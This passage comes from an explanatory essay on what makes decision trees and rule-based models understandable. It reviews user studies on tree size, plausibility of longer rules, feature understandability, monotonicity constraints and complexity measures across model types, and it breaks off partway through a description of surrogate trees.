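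The shapes of the trees make this less surprising. If every test has three outcomes, a tree with nine leaves has four tests, and a depth of 4 puts all four on one path. The deeper tree then gives two answers after one test, two more after two tests, two after three, and the last three after four. The shallower tree gives every answer after two tests. The deeper tree therefore needs fewer tests for some animals and more for others, which we can't tell from its maximum depth alone.

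The correlations are also less certain than they look because they are based on only 11 trees. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.97 for nodes and −0.05 to 0.87 for depth, so the true correlation with depth could be strong or close to zero. The interval for leaves is narrower, about 0.89 to 0.99, but it still applies only to trees like these. The formula assumes a random sample of trees, whereas Piltaver and colleagues chose theirs to cover a range of shapes.

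These correlations use the average of 52 people's ratings, which removes most of the disagreement among raters. Individual ratings were generally within one point of the average. One point is a large part of the range, because the scale has only five points and no tree's average rating was as high as "difficult to comprehend". The number of leaves predicts how a group will rank small trees much better than it predicts what one reader will find difficult.

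The weighted measures that Piltaver and colleagues proposed did not correlate better with the ratings than the plain leaf count did. With equal weights, the sum of leaf depths had a correlation of 0.74, and the version that counts the outcomes of each test had a correlation of 0.90. Weighting the second measure by the share of animals at each leaf raised its correlation to 0.94, still slightly below that of the leaf count.

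### Experts and students

The experts did better than the students in three of the four tasks with right and wrong answers. The gap depended on what they had to do:

| Task | Experts correct | Students correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 99% | About 97% |
| Explain | 96% | 83% |
| Discover | 89% | 64% |

In the validation task, students and experts were equally fast and accurate. In the classification task, a typical expert took 13 seconds and a typical student about two seconds longer. The best students were as good as some of the best experts.

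Following a path is easy to learn, so the students had nearly caught up with the experts after one course. Explaining how the answer could change and finding exceptions both require combining several paths, and the students made about three or four times as many mistakes as the experts on these tasks. An experiment that tested only students on classification would have missed most of this difference. Piltaver and colleagues similarly conclude that experiments on students alone could be biased.

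The experts in the study specialized in data mining, not zoology. The result shows that practice with trees helps people read them, but not how well a doctor without that practice would understand a medical tree.

The wording of a question could also matter more than the tree. When a statement in the validation task contained a negation, respondents were slower, found it harder and made more mistakes. This effect was larger than that of question depth, the number of leaves or the number of outcomes per test. A question such as "Does the tree predict no disease for patients who do not smoke?" is therefore likely to be harder than its positive version about the same tree. Piltaver and colleagues recommend avoiding negations in models where possible. For a binary test, this may mean using a label such as "under 65" instead of "not old".

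### Drawing style and names

In the comparison task, Piltaver and colleagues mostly kept the tree the same and changed how it looked. Respondents scored each comparison from −3 to 3, where 3 means one version is much more comprehensible than the other. The table shows the average preference for the version on the left.

| Preferred version | Alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured diagram with pie charts | Plain text | 2.31 |
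| Tree with 4 leaves | Tree with 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Coloured diagram with pie charts | Simpler diagram | 1.1 |
| Shallow branches on the left, deep ones on the right | Branches in random order | 0.56 |

The coloured diagrams came from Orange, a data-mining program, and the simpler ones from another program, Weka. Orange's pie charts show the share of training cases at a node that belongs to each class. Most respondents found the Orange diagram less comprehensible without the pie charts, but this difference was slightly smaller than the one between Orange and Weka. The pie charts therefore seem to account for most of Orange's advantage.

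Changing from plain text to a diagram made more difference to people's preferences than removing six of ten leaves. Replacing meaningless names with meaningful ones made somewhat less difference than removing the leaves, but more than adding colour and pie charts to a simple diagram. Only the pair of trees with different numbers of leaves differed in number of nodes, so a node count would not reflect the other preferences.

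Respondents may have preferred Orange because they had already answered 79 questions using trees drawn in its style, as Piltaver and colleagues acknowledge. Three students and one computing specialist still preferred Weka, perhaps because they found the extra colour confusing. The objection about prior exposure applies less to the names, since people already know what "feathers" means but would have to memorise what a random label stands for.

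Piltaver and colleagues asked only one opinion question about each of these features. They did not measure whether meaningful names or a tidier layout helped people classify animals faster or more accurately. Layout might matter more in larger trees, where the right branch is harder to find.

### Longer rules and new concepts

Experiments on rules can separate kinds of length that usually grow together in a tree. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on how people use explanations, describes six experiments of this kind, which match the work that Menaka Narayanan and colleagues published in 2018. Participants read rules about an alien's food preferences. For example, one rule might be that if the alien is coughing, the weather is windy, and another might give the alien's preferences in certain weather. The invented subject prevented people from answering from general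 knowledge. Other questions were about drugs.

The researchers varied the length of the rules, whether the rules introduced new concepts, and whether terms appeared more than once. They measured accuracy and response time, and asked participants how satisfied they were with the explanation. Participants were less accurate, slower and less satisfied when explanations were longer.

The disease rule illustrates the difference between length and new concepts. It can be written as "If the blood test is positive, or the patient is old and smokes, predict the disease." It can also be written with a new concept: "A patient who is old and smokes is high-risk. If the blood test is positive or the patient is high-risk, predict the disease." Both versions make the same predictions, but a reader of the second has to work out whether the patient is high-risk and remember the answer while reading on.

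In 2019 follow-up work, Isaac Lage and colleagues found that new concepts slowed people down more than extra length did, and that repeated terms had the least effect. If this also holds for trees, a total count of conditions overstates how much repeated conditions slow readers down. For example, the blood test appears in all four rules of the compact disease tree, but a reader who has understood it once probably needs less time for it after that.

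The finding about new concepts may not apply to terms people already know. Participants had to learn each concept during the experiment and used it only briefly. A doctor who uses "high-risk" every day would not need to look it up, and might be faster at reading the version that includes it.

### Counting operations

In 2019, Dylan Slack, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work with decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks. (A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.) In one task, participants worked out a model's output for a given input. In the other, they knew the original output and had to work out the new output after a small change to the input.

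Because these models do not all have nodes and leaves, the researchers counted the operations needed to run each model on the input, such as comparisons, additions and multiplications. For an old patient with a negative blood test, the compact disease tree takes three comparisons. The oblique test for the same rule takes six operations: three multiplications (two of them by 1), two additions and a comparison.

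Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, whereas Piltaver and colleagues found no relation between work and mistakes in their classification task. This may be because this experiment included harder arithmetic. Almost everyone answered almost every question about the animal trees correctly, which left little room for accuracy to vary. This experiment's results were also consistent with the common belief that people can follow trees and logistic regressions more easily than neural networks.

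For a tree, the operation count is nearly the same as the number of tests on the path, so in both experiments the work along the path is what matters for a single prediction. But 1 × 1 and 0.37 × 14.2 each count as one operation, although most people can do the first without thinking and need paper for the second.

### Predicting a game-playing tree

Some experiments with people do not test the effect of size. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study of a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Each of the 50 participants saw the tree with four situations from the game and had to work out its move in each. The researchers recorded the participants' accuracy and time, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

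This tests simulatability directly, and a game-playing tree is a useful change from trees that classify animals. But the study used only one game and one tree, which the researchers picked because it outperformed a neural network and gave the clearest rules. With no smaller or larger tree for comparison, even perfect scores could not be attributed to the tree's size. A group that saw the situations without the tree would also have helped, because people who know the game may guess sensible moves without reading any rules.

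The trust ratings have a similar limitation. Participants may trust a tree because its moves look sensible, because they could follow it, or because they like the idea of readable rules, and four questions and one rating cannot distinguish between these reasons.

### Small trees, short tasks and the clock

The largest trees that Piltaver and colleagues tested had 11 leaves. They kept the trees small so that the text would stay legible, and argued that people rarely use large trees in practice. But researchers who build trees often compare much larger ones, such as a tree with 25 leaves and another with 35. Experiments on small trees cannot show whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with size or jumps at some point, for example when the diagram no longer fits on a screen.

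All the participants in the two 2011 experiments were students, as were half of those who finished Piltaver and colleagues' survey. Bibal and colleagues' defence of using students works for questions such as whether deeper paths take longer to read. It is weaker for deciding how large a tree a hospital should use, because the students fell far behind the experts on the harder tasks.

The tasks were also short. In Piltaver and colleagues' survey, an average question took less than half a minute, and the tree stayed on the screen throughout. Someone who decides whether a bank should adopt a model has hours to study it, but she may also need to remember it in a meeting and explain it to colleagues. To choose one level of the survey's rating scale, respondents had to agree that they could easily remember the tree and explain it without looking at the picture, but they were never asked to do so.

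Piltaver and colleagues treat a shorter response time as a sign of a more comprehensible tree. Their data give this some support, since questions that took longer also seemed harder, and accuracy began to fall among questions that took more than about ten seconds. But response time also includes finding the right fact in a list of ten, moving the mouse and checking the answer. The survey also encouraged speed by showing respondents, after each task, how they compared with the best, average and worst performers. In interviews, respondents said this had turned the survey into a competition.

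Speed is a good measure when the reader needs to work quickly, as a nurse might when classifying patients by hand. But if a reader wants to know what the tree has learned, a fast answer may only show that she followed a path correctly. She could classify a hundred old smokers as diseased without noticing that the compact tree classifies them without using their blood test.

Bibal and colleagues list errors, response time and opinions as separate measures that researchers can combine. They suggest that time is especially useful when there is no clear right answer, as with a model that sorts cases into groups. Questions about trees do have right answers, so researchers can ask harder ones. For example, people could study trees with 5, 15 and 50 leaves for ten minutes, then describe the rule and classify new cases from memory. This would be close to the test that Muggleton and colleagues proposed,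 and it could show whether people understood a smaller tree better or only read it faster.

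## What besides size makes a model understandable?

Readers understand a model more easily when they know what its features mean and can name the concepts it uses. They are also more willing to accept it if it agrees with what they already know. None of this affects the node count. A very low count can even be a drawback, because readers sometimes reject a model for being too simple.

### Models that are too small

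According to Freitas's 2014 position paper, medical experts have preferred larger trees when these described the patient better. Tapio Elomaa gives the example of a tree with a single test, for fever, which doctors found unacceptable. Many illnesses cause fever, and a doctor who relied on the tree would have to ignore everything else she knew about the patient. Yet the tree is easy to read and, with three nodes and a depth of 1, does very well on every size proxy.

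*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* reports that Igor Kononenko met a similar reaction in 1993. Medical experts rejected the rules from a tree-learning program as too short. They preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs the evidence of each attribute separately and combines the results. These explanations listed every attribute, sorted into those that supported the diagnosis and those that counted against it. For an old smoker with a negative blood test, the list would show age and smoking on one side and the blood test on the other, along with all the patient's other recorded symptoms. It would be longer than the path in the disease tree, but probably closer to how a doctor weighs up a case.

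Michalski's distinction between two kinds of rule helps to explain this preference. A discriminative rule contains just enough to separate one category from the others, such as "an animal with a trunk is an elephant". A characteristic rule lists what the members of a category have in common, such as "elephants are large, heavy and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk". Someone who knows only the discriminative rule can pick out an elephant but knows little else about what one looks like.

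Most learning programs look for discriminative rules. On a standard dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, an ordinary rule learner starts with the rule that a mushroom with a foul odour is poisonous, which covers 2,160 mushrooms without error. A learner that scores candidate rules differently starts with a rule with five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring, and a silky stalk above the ring. It covers 2,192, also without error. The second rule takes longer to check, but a reader learns more from it about what many poisonous mushrooms look like.

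Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, describe the same contrast between two trees for the mushroom data. They trained neural networks to be easy for small trees to imitate. One of the resulting trees tests only whether the mushroom has an odour, so its average path length is 1. The other has an average path length of 6.1. Schaaf and colleagues considered it hardly possible to draw meaningful conclusions from the one-test tree, whereas the larger tree shows which features matter most and how they combine.

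This was their own judgement from looking at the diagrams, and they recommend studies with users. The one-test tree may also be less deficient than it looks. If the network it imitates classifies by odour alone, the tree describes that network completely, and a larger tree would describe a different network.

None of these cases shows that people failed to understand a small model. The doctors presumably understood the fever tree perfectly and rejected it anyway. Johannes Fürnkranz, Tomáš Kliegr and Heiko Paulheim, who wrote *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, keep three properties apart for this reason:

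- A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.
- It is more justifiable if it conflicts less with what the user already knows.
- It is more plausible if the user is more likely to accept it.

A model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling ones on even-numbered days is comprehensible but not justifiable. A model that predicts that tomorrow's temperature will be the same as today's is comprehensible and agrees with experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of the weather.

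A short rule can become more convincing without getting longer. In 2003, Dragan Gamberger and Nada Lavrač proposed listing "supporting factors" beside a learned rule. These are attributes that the rule doesn't need but that are much more common in one class than in the other. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these factors. The prediction still depends only on the short rule, so a nurse has no extra tests to check. But a doctor might mistake the supporting factors for part of the rule unless they are clearly labeled.

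### Agreement with what readers know

Experts often know in which direction a feature should affect the answer, even if they don't know by how much. A monotonicity constraint expresses this knowledge. Let f be the function that the model computes, and count "disease" as higher than "no disease". Then f is monotone in a feature if

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in that feature and x has the lower value.

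For smoking, this means changing a patient from non-smoker to smoker, with everything else the same, must never change the answer from "disease" to "no disease". The compact disease tree satisfies this constraint. If we swapped the two answers below its smoking test, the tree would predict disease for old non-smokers with a negative blood test and no disease for old smokers with the same result. Few doctors would accept that tree, even though it would still have seven nodes, a depth of 3 and an average path length of 1.78.

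A program could learn the reversed test from real records. Suppose many patients gave up smoking when they fell ill, and the hospital recorded them as non-smokers. Among 180 old patients with negative tests, 30 of the 90 smokers and 60 of the 90 non-smokers might then have the disease. A single leaf for all 180 would make 90 errors, while the reversed smoking test would make 60, which lowers the error rate by 0.03 in a dataset of 1,000 patients.

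A designer can rule out such a test with a hard constraint, which forbids every model that violates it, or discourage it with a soft constraint, which adds a penalty. With V as the number of violated constraints and β as the price of each, the cost used in pruning becomes

cost = R + αL + βV.

If α is 0.01, the reversed test lowers R by 0.03 and adds 0.01 for the extra leaf, for a net reduction of 0.02 before the penalty. The program keeps the test if β is below 0.02 and drops it if β is higher. A hard constraint has the same effect as an infinite β.

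Hard constraints are risky because data cannot correct them if the experts are wrong. With a soft constraint, strong evidence can outweigh the experts' opinion. Some relationships also have no single direction. For example, the risk of a disease that mostly affects infants and the elderly falls and then rises with age, so forcing it to only rise or only fall would make the model worse.

Michael Pazzani, Subramani Mani and William Shankle tested whether such conflicts matter to experts. They used a program to learn rules for dementia screening and asked neurologists how willing they would be to use the rules in practice. For example, a rule might contradict the neurologists' knowledge by treating a patient's failure to give the date as a sign of health. These conflicts predicted rejection better than rule length did.

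In 2001 the same researchers reported results for two medical problems, dementia screening and the risk of intellectual disability. Experts were on average more willing to use rules learned with monotonicity constraints, and these rules were at least as accurate as those learned without them. But willingness to use a rule measures how plausible people find it, and the neurologists may have understood the rules they rejected just as well as the ones they accepted.

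To enforce the constraints, Pazzani and colleagues' program ignored any attribute value that generally goes with a different class from the one the rule predicts. This can also keep redundant tests out of rules. The program would not consider "negative test" for a disease rule, so for old smokers it could arrive directly at the abductive explanation, "old and smoker". The compact disease tree as a whole is monotone in the blood test, even though one of its paths to "disease" includes a negative result. Some rules that experts find absurd may therefore come from sensible trees, and finding out whether the model itself is at fault requires checking its function as well as the wording of its rules.

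A count of violated constraints treats all of them as equally serious. *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, 2011) proposes a finer measure of justifiability and applies it to credit scoring and to predicting which customers will leave a company. The measure is essentially a sum over the variables, with each variable weighted by the fraction of cases where it is needed to tell the classes apart.

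The disease tree shows why this fraction matters. In the population where 30% of patients are old and 40% test positive, smoking affects the answer only for old patients with negative tests, who are 18% of patients. If the tree instead had the two branches of the blood test swapped, the error would affect everyone except old smokers, or 85% of patients. Each tree violates one constraint, but the second error affects far more patients. The weights also let experts count a mistake about one variable as worse than a mistake about another, so the score depends on whose knowledge it uses.

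People may also trust a rule more if its conditions are related in meaning. Paulheim noticed this in many people during earlier research on why some cities have a high quality of living. They would accept a rule about European capitals of culture with many book publishers, but found one about capitals of culture with many airlines less plausible. This was an informal observation, not a controlled comparison.

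Making rules more coherent may reduce accuracy only slightly when several combinations of features split the data in similar ways. In data on unemployment in the French departments, rules that combined latitude with longitude, population with area, or latitude with population all roughly separated mainland France from the overseas departments. A program can choose the pair that belongs together. In 2014, Alexander Gabriel and colleagues built such a program, which used a dictionary network to measure how closely the names of two features are related. They found that it produced more coherent rules without a significant loss of accuracy.

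### Why a longer rule can be more convincing

The five experiments in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim recruited 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada through a crowdsourcing website. In the first three experiments, participants saw pairs of rules learned by a program. The two rules in a pair usually differed in length but covered a similar number of cases with similar accuracy. Participants compared the rules' plausibility on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other.

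The rules were about poisonous mushrooms, the quality of living in cities, traffic deaths in different countries, and film ratings. The researchers chose these subjects because lay people can understand the rules but are unlikely to know whether they are true.

The first experiment measured the effect of length, the fourth the effect of relevance, and the fifth the effect of how well known a condition is. The table shows rank correlations (Kendall's τ), which run from −1 to 1. A positive value means people tended to prefer the rule with more of the property. An asterisk marks values that differ significantly from zero.

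| Subject | Rule pairs | Length | Most relevant condition | Best-known condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37* | 0.11* | – |
| Quality of living | 36 | 0.20* | 0.31* | 0.07 |
| Traffic | 80 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Films | 32 | −0.01 | 0.22* | −0.07 |

People preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities, and length made no clear difference for traffic or films. The mushroom result is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the analysis treated 250 judgements about only ten pairs of rules as independent. A short rule can also be more convincing than a longer one. In Paulheim's earlier study of cities, people gave high ratings to the one-condition rule that a city with many events has a high quality of living, and low ratings to a rule about having at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000.

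Fürnkranz and colleagues look for explanations in psychology, beginning with the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman thought people judged how well each description resembled Linda instead of how probable it was.

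Preferring longer rules may not be the same mistake. The extra detail in the Linda problem is part of what people are asked to predict, so it can only lower the probability, whereas extra detail in a rule is part of the condition and can raise the probability of the prediction. For example, old smokers may well have a disease more often than old people in general. Participants in the first experiment did not know how accurate the rules were, so it could have been reasonable for them to guess that the more specific rule was more accurate.

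People may also misread the word "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" normally means that he invited both groups, not only the people who belong to both. Someone who reads "old and a smoker" this way will think that the longer rule covers more patients than "old", when it covers fewer. The second experiment therefore included extra test questions that people with this misunderstanding would get wrong. Among participants who passed, the correlation with length disappeared for cities (from 0.20 to −0.03) and fell for mushrooms (from 0.37 to 0.28).

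The misunderstanding may explain part of the preference, but the extra questions also changed who took part. The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who remained may have been more careful readers in general, so the experiment cannot show that understanding "and" changed their preferences.

The third experiment tested whether people pay too little attention to sample size. It used only the film rules and also showed participants each rule's confidence, which is the share of matching films for which the prediction is right, and its support, which the researchers describe as the weight of evidence behind a rule. In one pair, a rule about English-language films was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. A longer rule, about English-language films from 2010, was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. The longer rule's one-point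 advantage means very little, because the standard error of its 53% is almost seven points.

When participants could see these figures, they tended to prefer the rule with the higher confidence (a correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.00 without the figures), but support still had no significant effect. Adding conditions often raises a rule's confidence but reduces the number of cases it covers, so people who look only at confidence will tend to favour longer rules. Printing an accuracy figure beside every leaf of a tree may likewise lead people to overlook how many cases each leaf covers.

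For the fourth experiment, other participants rated how strongly each condition on its own suggested the predicted answer. For three of the four subjects, people preferred the rule that contained the single most relevant condition. The average relevance of a rule's conditions predicted preferences less consistently, and for mushrooms people tended to prefer the rule with the lower average (−0.19). One convincing condition can apparently make up for several irrelevant ones, and a longer rule is more likely to contain one.

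The fifth experiment tested the recognition heuristic, people's tendency to give more weight to things they have heard of. Fürnkranz and colleagues estimated how well known a condition is from the links to its Wikipedia article, but found no significant relationship with plausibility. This could mean recognition doesn't matter here, or that links are a poor measure of what people recognise.

All five experiments measured only how plausible participants found the rules. Participants never had to apply a rule to a new mushroom or city, so they could have preferred longer rules even if they would have made more mistakes using them. A preference for longer rules is therefore compatible with the evidence that people work more slowly, and sometimes less accurately, with larger models. Designers also have reason to be cautious about this preference, because people can find a rule more convincing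 when they misread "and" or see an irrelevant detail, even if the rule is no more accurate or easier to follow.

### Whether readers understand the features

A bank may tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was too low or because her "character" score was too low. Each explanation has one condition, but she will probably understand only the first. *The feature understandability scale for human-centred explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces a questionnaire to measure this difference.

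The researchers drafted statements about features from earlier research and revised them after interviews with six experts, two small focus groups and a pilot study with 89 people. Then 1,440 people each agreed or disagreed with 28 statements about each of three features from medicine, lending or hiring, such as body mass index, credit score or tumour stage. The researchers looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer in the same way, kept the best statements, and checked the groups on the half of the data they had set aside. The final scale has eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones.

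The statements fall into two groups. The first is about the feature and how it is measured, such as "I know what this feature measures". The second is about how the feature relates to the outcome: whether it should be used for the prediction, whether it is important, and whether its influence is fair.

The second group seems to measure justifiability rather than understanding. A homeowner who knows what her postcode is may still give it a low score because she considers it unfair for a bank to use it in a decision about her mortgage. A focus group participant raised the issue of unfair features, with postcodes as the example. Rossberg and colleagues left the issue out because they decided it was unrelated to understanding, yet the final scale includes a statement about fairness. The two groups of scores are correlated (0.48 for numerical features and about 0.65 for categorical ones), but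 a model with a single factor fitted the answers much worse. Reporting the two scores separately would distinguish understanding from justifiability.

The scale also records what people think they understand. Someone can be confident that she knows what a credit score represents but wrong about how lenders calculate it.

Before training a model, a designer could use the scores to choose features that are both informative and easy to understand. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues tried this on two datasets in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026). One dataset contains records of 7,043 telephone customers, some of whom switched to another company. The other contains physical measurements of 55,692 people and is used to predict who smokes.

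About 30 people rated how understandable each feature was. For each dataset, the researchers shortlisted the eight or nine most informative features and kept the five rated most understandable. For comparison, they also selected the five most informative features regardless of the ratings. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many trees, on each selection.

Choosing understandable features made almost no difference to accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 75.3% instead of 75.4% for the telephone customers and 75.5% instead of 75.4% for smoking. The average understandability score rose by 0.20 and 0.25 points, respectively, on the five-point scale. Using fewer features may have reduced accuracy more. A forest with all 24 physical measurements had an average balanced accuracy of 83.1%, although the training settings were not identical.

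The researchers then turned the most influential features for individual predictions into short texts. When 59 people rated these texts one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, the versions with more understandable features scored only 1.03 points higher for the telephone data and 0.08 points higher for the smoking data, and neither difference was statistically significant. But when 60 other people saw both versions side by side and chose the one they understood better, they picked the version with more understandable features significantly more often than expected by chance, in 185 of 300 choices for the telephone data and 200 of 300 for the smoking data.

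A direct comparison is more sensitive, because some people rate everything high and others rate everything low. These personal differences accounted for 55% of the remaining variation in ratings for the telephone data and 80% for the smoking data. Still, participants may have chosen a text because its words were familiar. The researchers suggest that future studies test comprehension directly.

The features chosen for the smoking data also show that an explanation can use a familiar feature and still puzzle readers. The features selected for informativeness included a liver enzyme and serum creatinine, while those selected for understandability had age and weight instead. Both sets included height. Readers know what height is but may not see why it would help predict whether someone smokes. It may help because men are taller on average and, in many countries, more likely to smoke.

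### Concepts with and without names

A model can also build new concepts out of its features, which can make it much shorter. Suppose a light is on whenever an even number of five switches are up. Without new concepts, a list needs 16 rules with five conditions each, one for each combination that turns the light on. Eight rules with two conditions each are enough if the list first defines whether an even number of the last two switches are up, then uses that to define the same for the last three, and so on. Someone who already knows what an even number is needs only the sentence that describes the light. The shortest description therefore depends on which concepts the reader has.

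Programs that learn rules in formal logic can invent such concepts themselves. To define "great-grandparent" using only "mother" and "father", a program needs eight rules with three conditions each, one rule for every possible line of descent. If it first invents a concept that covers both mothers and fathers, it needs only three rules and five conditions in total. But the program may give the concept an arbitrary name such as "p1". The reader then has fewer conditions to read but has to work out that "p1" means "parent".

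In 2017, Ute Schmid and colleagues tested whether the shorter version of a program is easier to use. They showed people differently structured definitions of family relations, such as grandfather, great-grandfather and ancestor, and timed their answers to questions about a family tree. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* reports that the results partly confirmed that a structure that shortens the program makes it more comprehensible. Neither meaningful names nor encouraging people to think of names for the invented concepts consistently made them faster.

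The weak effect on speed is surprising, given how clearly people prefer trees with meaningful names. Family relations may be a special case, because readers know them so well that they can recognise "parent" whatever it is called. Speed is also only one measure of understanding. In experiments of this kind reported in 2018, Muggleton and colleagues recorded how long people studied a definition, whether they recognised its meaning, and how long they took to name it. They concluded that a program's complexity and whether it contains unnamed concepts both affect how well people understand it.

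Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires a learned program to teach people more than the examples do. Such familiar material is unsuitable for testing this, because almost anyone can recognise a grandparent without help. In the version that Muggleton and colleagues disguised as chemistry, the learned definition was very short, so its value to readers had little to do with how much they had to read. It helped because the examples did not make the pattern obvious.

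Learned programs can also make people perform worse. In 2021, Lun Ai and colleagues compared people who learned simple two-player games on their own with people who also received explanations based on a machine-learned program. They proposed that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window". The program must be simple enough for a person to absorb, and applying it must take less mental work than solving the problem without it.

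People who received explanations within this window played significantly better than those who learned alone. When the explanations fell outside it, people played significantly worse than those who learned alone, so C(S, M(E)) was lower than C(S, E) in the notation of Muggleton and colleagues. This may be because they spent their effort on a rule they could not carry out and had less left for finding a workable strategy of their own.

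The first limit is on size, but it depends on how much a person can absorb. The second depends on what that person could do without the program. The same short rule could therefore help a beginner and slow down an experienced player who already has a quicker method.

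## Can models that are not trees be measured in the same way?

Researchers can count something in almost any model, but no count yet puts trees, weighted sums and neural networks on a single scale of comprehensibility. This is partly because the units differ. A tree has nodes, a rule list has conditions, and a neural network has weights (the numbers it multiplies its inputs by), and nobody knows how many weights are as hard to read as one node.

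Jo and colleagues point out that "sparse" means different things for different models. A sparse tree has few leaves, while a sparse regression has few nonzero weights. A regression on 20 features can have at most 20 weights, but a tree on the same features can have many more leaves. A score of 15 is therefore close to the maximum for the regression but quite small for a tree. Ranking whole families of models doesn't solve the problem either because, as Lipton argued, a compact neural network may be easier to read than a very deep tree.

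### Counting the parameters behind a prediction

Jo and colleagues propose a common measure called decision complexity, the minimum number of parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction for a new case. For a tree they count all the nodes, and for a random forest the nodes of all its trees. A regression has one parameter per feature, plus perhaps a constant, and a neural network has one per connection. A nearest-neighbour model gives a new patient the most common diagnosis among the most similar patients on record, so they count every record.

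The table applies this to models a hospital might use for the disease rule. The weighted sum is the oblique test from earlier. The neural network has three inputs, four intermediate units and one output, so it has 3 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 16 connections.

| Model | Decision complexity | Work for one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 4 | 1 multiplication, 2 additions, 1 comparison |
| Compact tree | 7 | 1 to 3 tests |
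| Small neural network | 16 | 16 multiplications, plus additions |
| Forest of 100 trees like the compact one | 700 | 100 to 300 tests |
| Nearest neighbours, 1,000 records | 1,000 | 1,000 comparisons between patients |

The order is plausible, but the count for trees doesn't fit the definition. A patient with a positive blood test passes through the root and one leaf, so her prediction needs two nodes, not seven. In a neural network, every connection generally takes part in every prediction, so counting all of them is correct. Counting every node puts large trees at a disadvantage. A tree with ten tests on every path has a decision complexity of 2,047, although a reader needs only 11 of those nodes for any one patient. A network with 2,000 connections would get a slightly better score, although its reader would have to do 2,000 multiplications.

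The score for nearest neighbours is too harsh for a different reason. Jo and colleagues themselves note that even when the full set of records is far too large to grasp, people can understand that a single prediction was made because most of the similar cases had the same answer. The operation count that Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested on people is closer to the work of following a single prediction, but it would also include comparisons that a computer can do for the reader.

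### Policies rewritten as programs

A policy is a model that chooses actions, such as when to fire a lunar lander's engines. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding good results. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compares trees, oblique trees, weighted sums and small neural networks by translating them all into plain Python programs. Its two measures follow Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability. Program size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy, and the time a computer takes to choose one action represents the effort of following a single decision.

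They call the translation "unfolding", because the program writes out every step in sequence. Unfolded in this way, the compact disease tree becomes

```
if blood:
    return DISEASE
else:
    if old:
        if smoker:
            return DISEASE
        else:
            return NO_DISEASE
    else:
        return NO_DISEASE
```

and the weighted sum becomes

```
score = 2*blood + old + smoker
if score >= 2:
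    return DISEASE
else:
    return NO_DISEASE
```

Measured by size, the weighted sum is easier, since it takes 92 bytes and the tree takes 172. But the tree is easier when measured by the work of one prediction in the population where 30% of patients are old, because it needs 1.78 tests on average, while the sum always needs four operations.

Without unfolding, a policy can be a single line of code that passes the situation to a library function. That function may do thousands of multiplications at once on specialised hardware, while another policy runs one step at a time, so the difference in their running times is partly due to the software. When Kohler and colleagues measured policies without unfolding them, policies of the same kind got almost the same score even if one had many more parameters than another. That would imply that a large tree is as easy to read as a small one. After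 unfolding, the scores depended on each policy's complexity.

To get enough policies to compare, they trained simpler models to imitate neural networks that already performed well. In the simplest method, the imitator learns only from situations that the network reaches. A small early mistake can then lead it into situations it was not trained on. A better method runs the imitator, records the situations it reaches, and trains it on the actions the network would have taken there. Repeating this on different tasks produced roughly 40,000 policies. About 35,000 were for simple control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, 5,000 for simulated robots, and 400 for Atari games.

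Judged by running time, trees were easier to understand than neural networks, but judged by size, a neural network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No kind of policy had the best balance of performance and simplicity on every task by either measure. A small neural network had the best balance for landing the lunar lander, and a tree did for the game Pong. In the game Seaquest, where describing a situation takes 180 numbers, none of the simple policies reached the target score.

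Kohler and colleagues did not test any readers. They argue that their measures work because the results agree with earlier user studies, such as those that found trees easier than equations. This is weak support, because many other measures would also rank trees ahead of equations. A lower byte count also doesn't always mean that a program is easier to understand. Renaming "smoker" to "x" would make the disease program five bytes smaller but harder to understand, and 60 of the tree's 172 bytes are indentation, which makes the program easier to read. A decision table for the disease rule could also unfold into the same program as the tree, although the students in Huysmans and colleagues' experiment did better with tables.

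A policy chooses an action many times in a single game, so someone who has to check every move does more work when the game is long. Kohler and colleagues therefore also added up the running time over whole games and found the same trade-offs. But the length of a game can depend on the policy, so a policy may look simple by this measure only because its games end early.

### Surrogate trees and fidelity

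Another approach avoids the need for a common unit. A researcher trains a surrogate tree to imitate the neural network, and then measures the tree. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published a program for this, Trepan, in 1995. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019), in *TREPAN Reloaded*, describe how it works:

1. The network labels the training cases, and its answers replace the recorded ones.
2. The program picks the node of the tree where another test could help most.
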